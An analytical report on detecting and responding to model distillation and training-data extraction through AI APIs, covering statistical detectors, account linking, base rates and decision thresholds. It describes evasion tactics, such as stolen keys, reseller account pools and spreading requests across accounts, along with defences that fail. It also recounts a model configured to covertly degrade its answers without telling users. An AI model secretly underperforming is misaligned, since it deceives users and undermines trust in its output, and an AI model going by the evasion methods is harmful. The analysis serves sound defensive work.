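For the small shop whose help desk uses 200,000 output tokens a day, a rise of 0.3 standard errors is about 8%, or 16,500 tokens, which is enough for 33 short answers. Someone with stolen keys to 400 such accounts could collect 13,200 answers a day and have 100,000 in under eight days. Anthropic says resellers use keys stolen from legitimate customers, so established accounts with a normal history can be part of a campaign.

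In principle, the method can detect even smaller shifts. Suppose someone added Moonshot's 5.6 requests a day to each of 5,380 accounts like the shop's. If the answers were short, each account's output would rise by 1.4%, or about 0.05 standard errors, but the combined score would be 3.9.

That result depends on very accurate baselines. Harmless growth of 1.4% across those 5,380 accounts since the provider last updated their baselines would produce the same combined score.

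Accounts must also vary independently. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the combined score is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* instead of 1. A correlation of 0.01 among 400 accounts gives a standard deviation of 2.2, so a harmless group would exceed a score of 6 about once in 280 tests. A holiday, an outage or a new version of the model could easily cause that much correlation. Subtracting the day's typical change across the whole service removes part of it, but not the part specific to the group.

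The combined score works best when extraction is spread evenly across accounts. If one of the 400 accounts scores 10 and the rest average zero, the combined score is only about 0.5, so the provider still needs a threshold for individual accounts.

New accounts have no history to compare with, so the group's total is more informative. Moonshot's relayed requests came to about 30,000 a day, or 15 million output tokens if the answers were short. A single new account with that much traffic would be conspicuous.

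### Wrong links

Linking harmless accounts to those extracting data weakens the signal. If only half of the 400 accounts are extracting data, the average combined score is 3 instead of 6. If all 400 are, but they are grouped with 3,600 harmless accounts, the score falls to 1.9.

Wrong links can also create false alarms where there is no extraction. Suppose a provider links 400 accounts because their requests all come from the same block of internet addresses. The accounts belong to customers of one bookkeeping program, which runs on that block, and all are a little busier at the end of the month. With a shift of 0.3 each, the harmless group scores 6.

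The links between accounts must not depend on volume either. If a provider with 10,000 harmless accounts groups the 400 that are busiest relative to their baselines, their scores will average about 2.15 through selection alone, giving a combined score of 43. Testing many possible groups has a similar but milder effect. With 10,000 harmless groups and a cut-off of 3.5, two or three would trigger false alarms.

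Even a small error rate produces many false links because there are so many pairs. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs. If a rule wrongly links one unrelated pair in a thousand, it creates 50,000 false links, an average of ten for each account. If the provider then puts A, B and C in one group whenever A is linked to B and B is linked to C, nearly every account on the service ends up in the same group.

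Requiring two kinds of evidence, such as a shared payment card and matching request times, would reduce this to about 50 false links if each kind had the same error rate and the errors were unrelated. The errors will often be related, though, because colleagues at one company may pay with the same card, use the same office network and work the same hours.

Anthropic's February account describes clues of this kind. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that a program was distributing requests among them. That would also leave a statistical trace. If a program assigned 3 million requests at random to 3,500 accounts, nearly all accounts would receive between 770 and 950 requests each. Real customers' usage varies far more, as the figures for Alibaba's and Chutes's customers show.

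### What resellers do to a group

A group of linked accounts may serve more than one customer. Chinese companies often reach American models through resellers called "transfer stations", which open accounts in bulk and sell access to anyone. In February, Anthropic described a reseller that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Its September report described a single account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

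Distillers can also share a reseller or use more than one. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that treats each pool as one organisation would count Alibaba twice and group it with DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The companies may use more than one provider. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that central systems send each request through whichever API, cloud platform or reseller has capacity. A campaign that appears to stop at one provider may therefore have moved to another. For this reason, the agencies recommend that providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see, although SecureWorld points out that competing companies have no established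 way to do this.

In some cases the volume looks ordinary because the transcripts come from people using the provider's service in the ordinary way. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. It also believes that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect its customers' exchanges. No volume detector could recognise this extraction, because the same requests would have arrived if the intermediary had not kept the transcripts. A provider might still recognise the reseller and close its accounts for breaking the access rules, without proving that anyone trained a model on the results.

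### Detectors that read prompts

Reading the prompts can help identify extraction when output volume doesn't. Google describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google inferred this purpose from the breadth of the questions. At 500 tokens each, 100,000 answers would total 50 million output tokens, the same number as the marketplace's product descriptions.

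PRADA, an early detector published by Mika Juuti and colleagues in 2019, monitored queries to image classifiers. It measured the distance between each new query and the nearest earlier query from the same account, then checked whether those distances were normally distributed. Artificial images made for extraction tended to disturb that distribution. In the original tests, PRADA detected every attack without false alarms.

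PRADA's original method doesn't work on text. When Liu, Guo and Dong ran it on prompts, it flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of extractors, which is no better than chance. SEAT, a 2021 successor that looks for accounts with many similar queries, flagged 14.3% of harmless users and only 15.0% of extractors. In SEAT's original tests on images, attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Given the numbers of accounts in Anthropic's reports, that increase might not deter a large company.

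Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector, whose sensitivity to a contaminated baseline came up earlier, doesn't judge individual prompts. It compares whole windows of traffic using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

1. A small language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The detector compares 1,000 pairs of harmless batches with each other and sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences.
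3. It collects 1,500 new prompts, compares them with 20 harmless batches of the same size, and averages the results.
4. If the average is above the threshold, it flags the window.

To measure the difference between two batches, the detector uses a similarity score for pairs of prompts, which is 1 for identical prompts and falls towards 0 as their meanings diverge. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average similarity within the first batch + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them

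If all three averages are 0.4, the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0, and the batches look alike. If the new prompts resemble each other more, with an average of 0.5, but are no closer to the harmless ones, the result is 0.1.

The table shows the share of windows that each detector flagged, averaged over 14 pairings of extraction prompts with harmless ones. Liu, Guo and Dong adapted the older methods to use the same windows and text representation. Mahalanobis distance is a standard measure of how far a value lies from the centre of a data set.

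| Detector | Harmless windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | 25% extraction | All extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector does better at a 5% share, but it flags one harmless window in seven.

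The detector flagged 0.3% of harmless windows, though a 95th-percentile threshold should flag about 5%. Most of the difference probably comes from averaging over 20 batches, which makes the new scores less variable than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With one batch instead of 20, the detector flagged 5.3%.

If extraction prompts make up a fraction *ρ* of the window, the average squared discrepancy (MMD²) is *ρ*² times its value for pure extraction. This average is a hundredth of the full value at a 10% share and a four-hundredth at 5%, so detection declines quickly at low shares.

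Larger windows can compensate for a smaller share, since chance variation in MMD² falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of prompts. Halving the share therefore requires about four times as many prompts. By this estimate, a 10% share in 1,500 prompts would be as easy to detect as a 5% share in 6,000 or a 1% share in 150,000. In Liu, Guo and Dong's tests on five of the pairings, increasing the window from 100 prompts to 1,500 raised the detection rate at a 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%.

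In the one case tested, choosing extraction prompts that looked more like harmless ones lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% or 78%, depending on the method. It also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window.

The window size matters a great deal when extraction is spread over many accounts. At the rate of its busiest day, an average Alibaba account would have filled a window of 1,500 prompts in less than two days. An account in Moonshot's relay would have taken about nine months. If the provider links all 5,380 relay accounts, their combined prompts fill 20 windows a day.

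Pooling the whole service's traffic avoids the need to link accounts but dilutes the extraction. Chutes averaged 16.8 million requests a day. On a service that size, Alibaba's peak would be about 15% of all traffic, which would be enough to detect if the test results carried over. Moonshot's 30,000 requests would be less than 0.2%.

### How well the test data represent API traffic

The test results may not carry over to real APIs, because most of the "harmless traffic" is not API traffic. The prompts came from four published extraction methods and a few public datasets.

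| Extraction method | Extraction prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Query-Efficient-Med | Generated medical questions | Medical conversations from WildChat |
| Model Leeching | Reading questions inside a fixed template | The same kind of questions without the template |
| MeaeQ | Text based on Wikipedia | Hate-speech data, news articles or film reviews |
| BERT-API | Text based on Wikipedia | Film reviews, sentence pairs or reading questions |

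Only the WildChat prompts came from people using a chat model. In most of the other pairings, the detector just has to distinguish Wikipedia text from one other kind of text, such as film reviews. A provider's traffic contains code, contracts, homework and customer complaints in many languages, and extraction prompts could resemble any of it.

The harmless windows in the tests also came from the same datasets as the baseline, so the tests didn't include the new customers and changes over time that a real service sees. The marketplace's 100,000 product prompts would differ sharply from the service's usual traffic, and the detector would probably flag any window made up mostly of them. The 0.3% false positive rate was measured without such customers.

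The rate is also less precise than the number of windows suggests. Liu, Guo and Dong tested 50 harmless windows for each pairing and ran the whole procedure three times, for a total of 2,100 windows. But BoolQ, one of the sets of reading questions, has fewer than 16,000 questions, and they held back a fifth for testing. Fifty windows of 1,500 prompts would use each held-back question more than 20 times on average, so the windows are far from independent.

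Long prompts are a further problem, because the language model behind the main results, bge-small-en-v1.5, accepts at most 512 tokens of English, and programming prompts on OpenRouter often exceed 20,000. If the detector used only the start of such a prompt, that text might be little more than the standing instructions that every user of the same coding agent sends.

The extraction prompts are also less varied than those in recent campaigns. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek selected requests from people using coding tools such as Claude Code. Those people had written the prompts for their own work, so the prompts could look almost exactly like Claude's normal coding traffic. Alibaba's campaign would be easier to recognise from its text because its program added the same instruction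 to every request. Searching for that instruction might work better than any comparison of meanings.

Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge many of these limits. They say their tests don't cover multi-turn conversations, tool use or the full range of production traffic, and that a fixed baseline can go out of date. They present the detector as a baseline for monitoring, not a complete defence. The results are good evidence that many individually ordinary prompts can add up to a recognisable pattern, but they only weakly indicate how many honest customers the detector would flag on a real service.

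### Checking output for memorised text

A provider can look for training-data extraction by comparing the model's responses with its training data, much as Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of web pages. The provider has an advantage over outside researchers because it knows what the training data were.

A simple version would look up every run of 50 tokens in each response. A 500-token response contains 451 such runs. The provider can cut its training data into consecutive 25-token blocks and index only those, because any 50-token match must contain a whole block. A trillion tokens make 40 billion blocks, and storing an eight-byte numerical fingerprint of each would take 320 gigabytes. The detector looks up each 25-token run in a response and checks any match against the full text. At Chutes's output, that would mean about 79,000 lookups a second, which is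 a considerable but manageable load.

The useful measure is the share of an account's output that matches existing text. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, this share was 0.02% for ChatGPT in normal use and about 3% during the attack. At those rates, an account with 100,000 output tokens would have 20 matching tokens in normal use and about 3,000 during an attack. The Harry Potter run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have tens of thousands and the failed *Catch-22* run at most a few hundred, so this check can distinguish two runs with similar token counts.

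Some matches come from ordinary use. Many people ask for software licences, statutes, scripture and famous speeches, and models often reproduce them. A customer who asks for corrections to a long document will get most of it back, and that document may also be in the training data. The provider can ignore passages that already appear in the prompt, which would remove the corrected document. It would not remove the book run, because each reply there continued the text instead of repeating it. Comparing the response with the prompt could also help find someone copying private documents out of an application's context, though a request for corrections would look much the same.

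A check for exact matches misses text with small changes. It could also miss much of what Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues recovered with their fine-tuned models. Distinct long matches made up about 0.027% of those models' output, close to the rate for ChatGPT in normal use. The true share would be higher if several of the 100 versions contained the same passage.

An incomplete index misses even more, as Nasr and colleagues' manual web search showed. A company that rents a model through Bedrock is worse off than the provider because it usually doesn't have the training data.

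Checks for memorised text don't help against distillation, because the answers a distiller wants are mostly new text. They also require the provider to process every response, which some customers' contracts may not allow.

### Evidence on output volume alone

Measuring how well output volume detects extraction would require API logs that label both extraction and legitimate traffic. The published evidence meets only part of this requirement. Liu, Guo and Dong have labels for both kinds of traffic, but their detector uses only the prompts. They suggest adding response information, timestamps and account details in future work.

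Ahmed and colleagues give exact token counts for known extraction runs, but no legitimate traffic for comparison. Anthropic's September report gives the number of exchanges in large campaigns, and sometimes the number of accounts, but not how many legitimate accounts had the same volume. The small 2016 test of the producer-consumer ratio included both kinds of traffic, but on an ordinary computer network rather than an inference API.

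None of these can be used to calculate a detection rate for output volume. The nearest substitute is to apply a threshold, such as the peer group's limit of 2.1 million tokens a day, to the known cases. That limit would miss the Harry Potter run and the average account in the Zhipu, Xiaomi and Moonshot campaigns. It would catch an average Alibaba account only if its answers were long. This method can't give a false positive rate, which depends on how many honest customers receive more than 2.1 million tokens in a day.

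## What an alarm is worth: base rates, costs of error and responses

Very few accounts extract data, so even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Computer security researchers met the same problem in intrusion detection systems, which search logs for signs of hackers. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of such systems. Axelsson's later version of the argument, *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the term "Bayesian detection rate" for precision.

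### From error rates to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of extracting accounts that the detector flags, and *f* the false positive rate. Extracting accounts that trigger an alarm make up *bd* of all accounts, and harmless ones that do so make up (1 − *b*)*f*. Therefore

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 100 of them are extracting data. A detector that catches 90% of extractors flags 90 of them. The table shows what happens at three false positive rates.

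| False positive rate | Extracting accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

In the first row, catching all 100 extractors would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting false positives by 90% would raise it to 8.3%.

Working in odds makes it easier to add further evidence. An alarm multiplies the odds that an account is extracting by *d*/*f*, which is 90 in the first row. The odds rise from 1:9,999 before the alarm to about 1:111 after it. The alarm is strong evidence, but the starting odds are so low that the account is still almost certainly not extracting.

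### False positives per request, window and account

A false positive rate means little without its unit. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and an account makes 1,000 requests a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a day is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> = 63%

A provider that investigated every account with a flagged request would investigate most of its busy customers every day.

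In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a customer whose prompts confuse the detector once will probably send more like them. In an extreme case, the detector might flag every request from one harmless account in a thousand and none from the others. The false-alarm rate would still be 0.1% per request, but it would also be only 0.1% per account. A provider therefore has to measure the rate per account directly.

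False positive rates are easily quoted for the wrong unit. *The Hydra Account Problem*, a blog post from Didit, a company that sells identity checks, gives the prompt-text detector by Liu, Guo and Dong a 0.3% false positive rate "on benign queries". The rate applies to windows of 1,500 prompts. If it applied to single prompts and the errors were independent, about 99% of harmless windows would contain at least one false flag.

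The period over which false alarms are counted also matters. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per account per day, 31% of harmless accounts would trigger at least one false alarm in a year if the days were independent.

### How common extraction is

In February 2026, Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in three distillation campaigns. Sacra, which publishes research on companies' finances, reports that Anthropic had about 40 million customers in September. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rough base rate of 0.06%. With a detection rate of 90%, precision would be about 5% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 35% at 0.1%.

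The true base rate could be well above or below 0.06%. The 24,000 accounts exclude any that Anthropic missed, and they may not all have been open at once. One customer can have several accounts. Most of the 40 million are probably subscribers to a chat service, since customers other than the largest pay about $230 a year on average. The base rate among API accounts could therefore be much higher.

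The base rate will also vary between groups of accounts. If 10% of accounts contained 90% of the extractors, the base rate in that group would be 0.54%, nine times the overall rate. The detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of 83% there. New accounts that share a payment card with a banned account might be such a group.

The total number of banned accounts is a poor substitute for the base rate of data extraction. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, but this count includes bans for violating any of the company's policies, including its rules on which countries it serves.

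A figure from Anthropic's stock market listing is even easier to misread. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of what it earned between January and September 2026 came from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the estimate is in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. An amended filing of 2 November repeats it.

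The customers Anthropic flagged accounted for 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) points out that this is not a forecast of lost business. Anthropic didn't estimate how much of the revenue stricter enforcement would affect.

The estimate isn't a base rate for extraction, because it covers every kind of violation and is a share of revenue, which comes mostly from a small fraction of customers. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each paying at least $100,000 over 12 months, contributed 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. At those averages, 6% of revenue could come from about 970 large customers (0.002% of all customers) or from 9 million small ones (23%).

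### Alarms that reveal other misuse

A false alarm about extraction can still reveal other misuse. The same jump in output can come from a company translating its manuals or from someone using a key that was stolen from a company and resold, and the stolen key needs urgent attention.

Suppose that, besides the 100 accounts extracting data, 900 of the provider's million accounts have stolen keys that are being used for other purposes. If the detector catches 90% of each group and flags 0.1% of the remaining accounts, it raises about 1,900 alarms. Of these, 90 (4.7%) are for extraction and 810 are for stolen keys used for other purposes, so nearly half the alarms identify activity the provider would want to stop.

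A provider that records only whether each alarm was caused by extraction would conclude that the detector was almost useless. Recording whether the cause was harmless activity, extraction or other misuse would allow a fairer assessment. It would also show whether a simpler detector for stolen keys could catch most of the same misuse.

The usual evidence for a stolen key is a change in how the key is used. Requests may arrive from new addresses, for models the customer has never used, or at hours when its staff are asleep. If a thief has sold access to many people, their prompts may cover unrelated subjects in several languages. That breadth could look like a distiller's question set, so it is weak evidence of distillation on an account with a stolen key.

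The account holder is the victim here, and may be facing a large bill. Replacing the key, with the customer's agreement, stops the thief but briefly interrupts the customer's service. Banning the account would also stop the thief, but it would cut off the customer. The provider still needs to find out whether the thief was collecting answers, because a distiller will probably come back with another key.

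### The order of investigation

An analyst should start with the records that reveal the least about the customer and read prompts and responses last. Billing records show total output and growth without revealing any text. Contracts, job identifiers and agreed test plans can then explain much of the unusual traffic. Payment details, addresses and request times can link an account to others, but they are more intrusive because they can show where and when a customer's staff work.

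The table shows what happens to the million accounts in this process, assuming that each of the two middle stages clears 90% of the remaining harmless accounts and wrongly clears 5% of the extractors.

| Stage | Extracting accounts left | Harmless accounts left | Share extracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the volume alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After checking contracts and known jobs | 86 | 1,000 | 7.9% |
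| After checking payments, addresses and timing | 81 | 100 | 45% |

If analysts read prompts immediately after an alarm, they would read those of about 111 harmless customers for every extractor. Running the other checks first would reduce that to about 1.2, but would miss nine extractors. The reduction depends on each check adding new information, so a second volume statistic would clear far fewer accounts.

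Automated screening can come before human reading. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system for catching attempts to get harmful material out of a model. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything, it can make more mistakes without annoying users. A volume alarm can also serve as a first stage, provided that nobody treats it as proof of extraction.

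Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and responses. An analyst who gets an alarm the next morning can't read the prompts and responses that triggered it. If the contract allows, the provider may be able to run a classifier while it handles each request and keep only the result. Otherwise it has to rely on token counts, account details and what the customer is willing to share.

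Keeping more text can also hurt a provider's business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions data retention issues with Claude Fable when explaining why Anthropic struggled against its competitors in the third quarter of 2026.

Defenders can also wait for more evidence before responding to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set this waiting time, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

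How much waiting for a second alarm helps depends on what caused the first. If a second day's alarm were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds by another 90 and raise the probability of extraction from 0.9% to 45%. But a harmless customer with a month-long translation job will probably trigger the detector again. If 80% of wrongly flagged accounts are flagged again the next day, the second alarm raises the probability only to about 1%.

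Waiting also gives an extractor more time. Someone collecting 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, spread evenly over 30 days, would get 23% of them in the first week.

### When to act

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account is extracting data. If it is, the extraction will do harm *H*, and a response will prevent a share *e* of that harm. If the account is legitimate, the response will do harm *C* to the customer. The provider should act when the expected harm prevented exceeds the expected harm caused:

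*peH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eH*)

A fuller version would add staff time to the costs. The next table puts the harm from leaving an extractor alone at $20,000. All the figures are invented, and a provider would have to replace them with its own.

| Response | Share of harm prevented | Harm to a legitimate customer | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
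| Asking the customer | 10% | $20 | 1.0% |
| Rate limit | 50% | $500 | 4.8% |
| Output cap | 30% | $500 | 7.7% |
| Refusing suspicious requests | 60% | $2,000 | 14% |
| Altering responses covertly | 50% | $5,000 | 33% |
| Ban | 80% | $20,000 | 56% |

On these numbers, an alarm with a precision of 0.9% doesn't justify even asking the customer a question, though it may justify looking at the contract. A precision of 8.3% justifies the first three responses. After the triage above, precision is 45%, which justifies every response except a ban.

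When several responses satisfy the inequality, the best one has the largest difference between the two sides. At 8.3%, a rate limit is worth about $370 per flagged account, a question $150 and an output cap $40. At 45%, refusing suspicious requests is worth about $4,300 and a rate limit about $4,200, so small changes in the assumptions could reverse their order.

Watching an account more closely doesn't appear in the table because it prevents no harm by itself. Closer watching is worthwhile if the result could change what the provider does next and the extractor won't take much data in the meantime.

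Asking the customer to explain the usage can also produce evidence. Suppose 80% of legitimate customers can show a catalogue, a contract or something similar, and only 20% of extractors can. If a customer can't show anything, the odds of extraction rise fourfold, which raises a probability of 8.3% to about 27%. But the question also warns a real extractor, so an analyst may want to finish checking for linked accounts before sending it.

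A rate limit slows legitimate customers as much as distillers. At 500,000 output tokens a day, a distiller would need 100 days instead of 30 to collect 100,000 short answers, and the online marketplace would need just as long to generate its product descriptions. The distiller can get back on schedule by using four accounts, but a marketplace with a launch date is more likely to complain or leave.

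An output cap of 1,000 tokens per response would interfere with anyone collecting long reasoning, but it would also cut off essays, programs and solutions to mathematics problems. It would not affect the Harry Potter run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which replies never exceeded 250 tokens.

Bans need the strongest evidence, partly because the harm varies widely between customers. Losing a chatbot for a week might be a nuisance for one person, but a software company could lose its whole product. If a wrongful ban did $2.2 million of harm, as much as the average large Anthropic customer pays in a year, the threshold would rise from 56% to 99.3%. A large account can also extract more, so *H* may be higher too, but the provider should at least call the customer before closing the account.

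*H* is the most uncertain value in the calculation. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models, but called distillation "far from the only factor" in the companies' progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models further.

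If a rival would have developed the same ability six months later anyway, extraction has only saved it six months. Lowering *H* from $20,000 to $2,000 raises the threshold for a rate limit from 4.8% to 33%, and the threshold for a ban from 56% to 93%. Anthropic would put *H* much higher, since it argues that distilled models spread dangerous capabilities without the original safeguards.

The rule also includes harm to everyone, while a provider may care mostly about harm to itself. According to 许, Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing is the easier choice, because defences cost money and keep out distillers, who are paying customers.

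### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in late 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic described new defences that mainly protect Claude's reasoning. 许 reports three layers:

- The first restricts access to reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation history they send to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which closes off one way of getting at protected reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
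- The second is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Its false positive rate is below 0.1%.
- The third makes repeated attempts expensive. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%.

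Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began.

许 doesn't give a unit for the 0.1%, but it is probably a rate per request, since the classifier blocks requests. A service with as much traffic as Chutes could then wrongly block up to 16,800 requests a day. Each mistake would cost little. If a customer's requests all cost the same and are wrongly blocked at the average rate, the blocked ones account for less than 0.1% of the bill. This low *C* justifies blocking a request on much weaker evidence than closing an account would require. Customers whose ordinary work resembles an extraction attempt could be blocked more often than average, and could pay for blocked requests every day.

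According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that the new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. This figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is a large improvement for one kind of extraction, but the collection of ordinary answers may not have fallen as much, and Anthropic can count only the distillers it recognises.

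Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away. At the $15 per million tokens used earlier for a fine-tuned GPT-4o, ten trillion tokens would bring in $150 million, or less than 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Distillers may therefore account for only a small part of the 5% to 7% of revenue that came from rule-breaking customers, though the two figures measure different things and actual prices could be quite different.

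The restriction on editing history also forced some developers to update their software. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to less protected models, so it wants other providers to adopt similar defences. If they don't, its measures will prevent less harm overall than the fall in harvested data suggests.

OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes an approach combining model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

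A lower success rate could also make extraction easier to see in usage records. Collecting 100,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 185,000 attempts at a 54.0% success rate but 50 million at 0.2%. Few distillers would make that many attempts, and those who did would stand out for their number of requests, even if not for their output.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. Problems with an agent often appear first in its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning can let a bad process run longer. Under the decision rule, this counts as a harm to every customer, whether or not the provider has flagged them.

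Evidence also suggests that hiding reasoning prevents less harm than providers hope. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, but a real distiller may then train the student further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. They found that some defences that first looked effective failed after this extra training. Data easily available from current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did.

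This seems to conflict with the companies' own tests. Anthropic's student learned more from full reasoning than from summaries, and O'Shei reports the same for OpenAI's students even after light reinforcement learning. Heavier training might close the gap, or the results might differ because of the tasks and models used. Until someone tests both defences under the same conditions, a provider should probably use a lower *e* for hidden reasoning than the fall in extracted tokens implies. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that examine batches of requests could be more effective.

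### The dispute over hidden countermeasures

A provider can give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, instead of refusing their requests. The distiller then doesn't know which answers to discard and can't easily find out what triggered the change. Legitimate customers who are flagged by mistake also don't know which answers are worse, and they can't appeal.

Anthropic tried something similar in June 2026. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it said in the technical documentation that the model would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and limit its own effectiveness without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the safeguards visible. It explained, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), that visible safeguards take time to build because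 people can probe them, so they have to be robust, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and have very few false positives. Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards because it wanted to release the model quickly, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

WinBuzzer (2026) describes the same safeguards as protection against distillation, but Anthropic's wording refers to work on building advanced language models. These activities overlap only partly. An engineer asking for help with a training program may not be trying to copy Claude, while a distiller can collect 100,000 answers about chemistry without mentioning language models. The episode is therefore good evidence of how customers react to hidden safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how those safeguards affect distillation.

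Researchers objected that hidden changes to a model's answers could distort their evaluations. A company comparing models before a purchase might send 12,400 benchmark questions in a few days, trigger a volume alarm, and receive weaker answers. The resulting score wouldn't reflect the model it planned to evaluate. If the company published the score, it would mislead other people too.

Secrecy also makes false positives harder to count. If a provider visibly refuses requests from 1,000 harmless customers and 5% complain, it learns of 50 mistakes. If it quietly alters their answers instead, most will never know they have something to report. Anthropic may have been right that its hidden safeguards made few errors, but customers had no practical way to check.

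Under the revised policy, flagged requests visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and API customers get a reason for the refusal. WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may produce more false positives while the classifiers improve. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.
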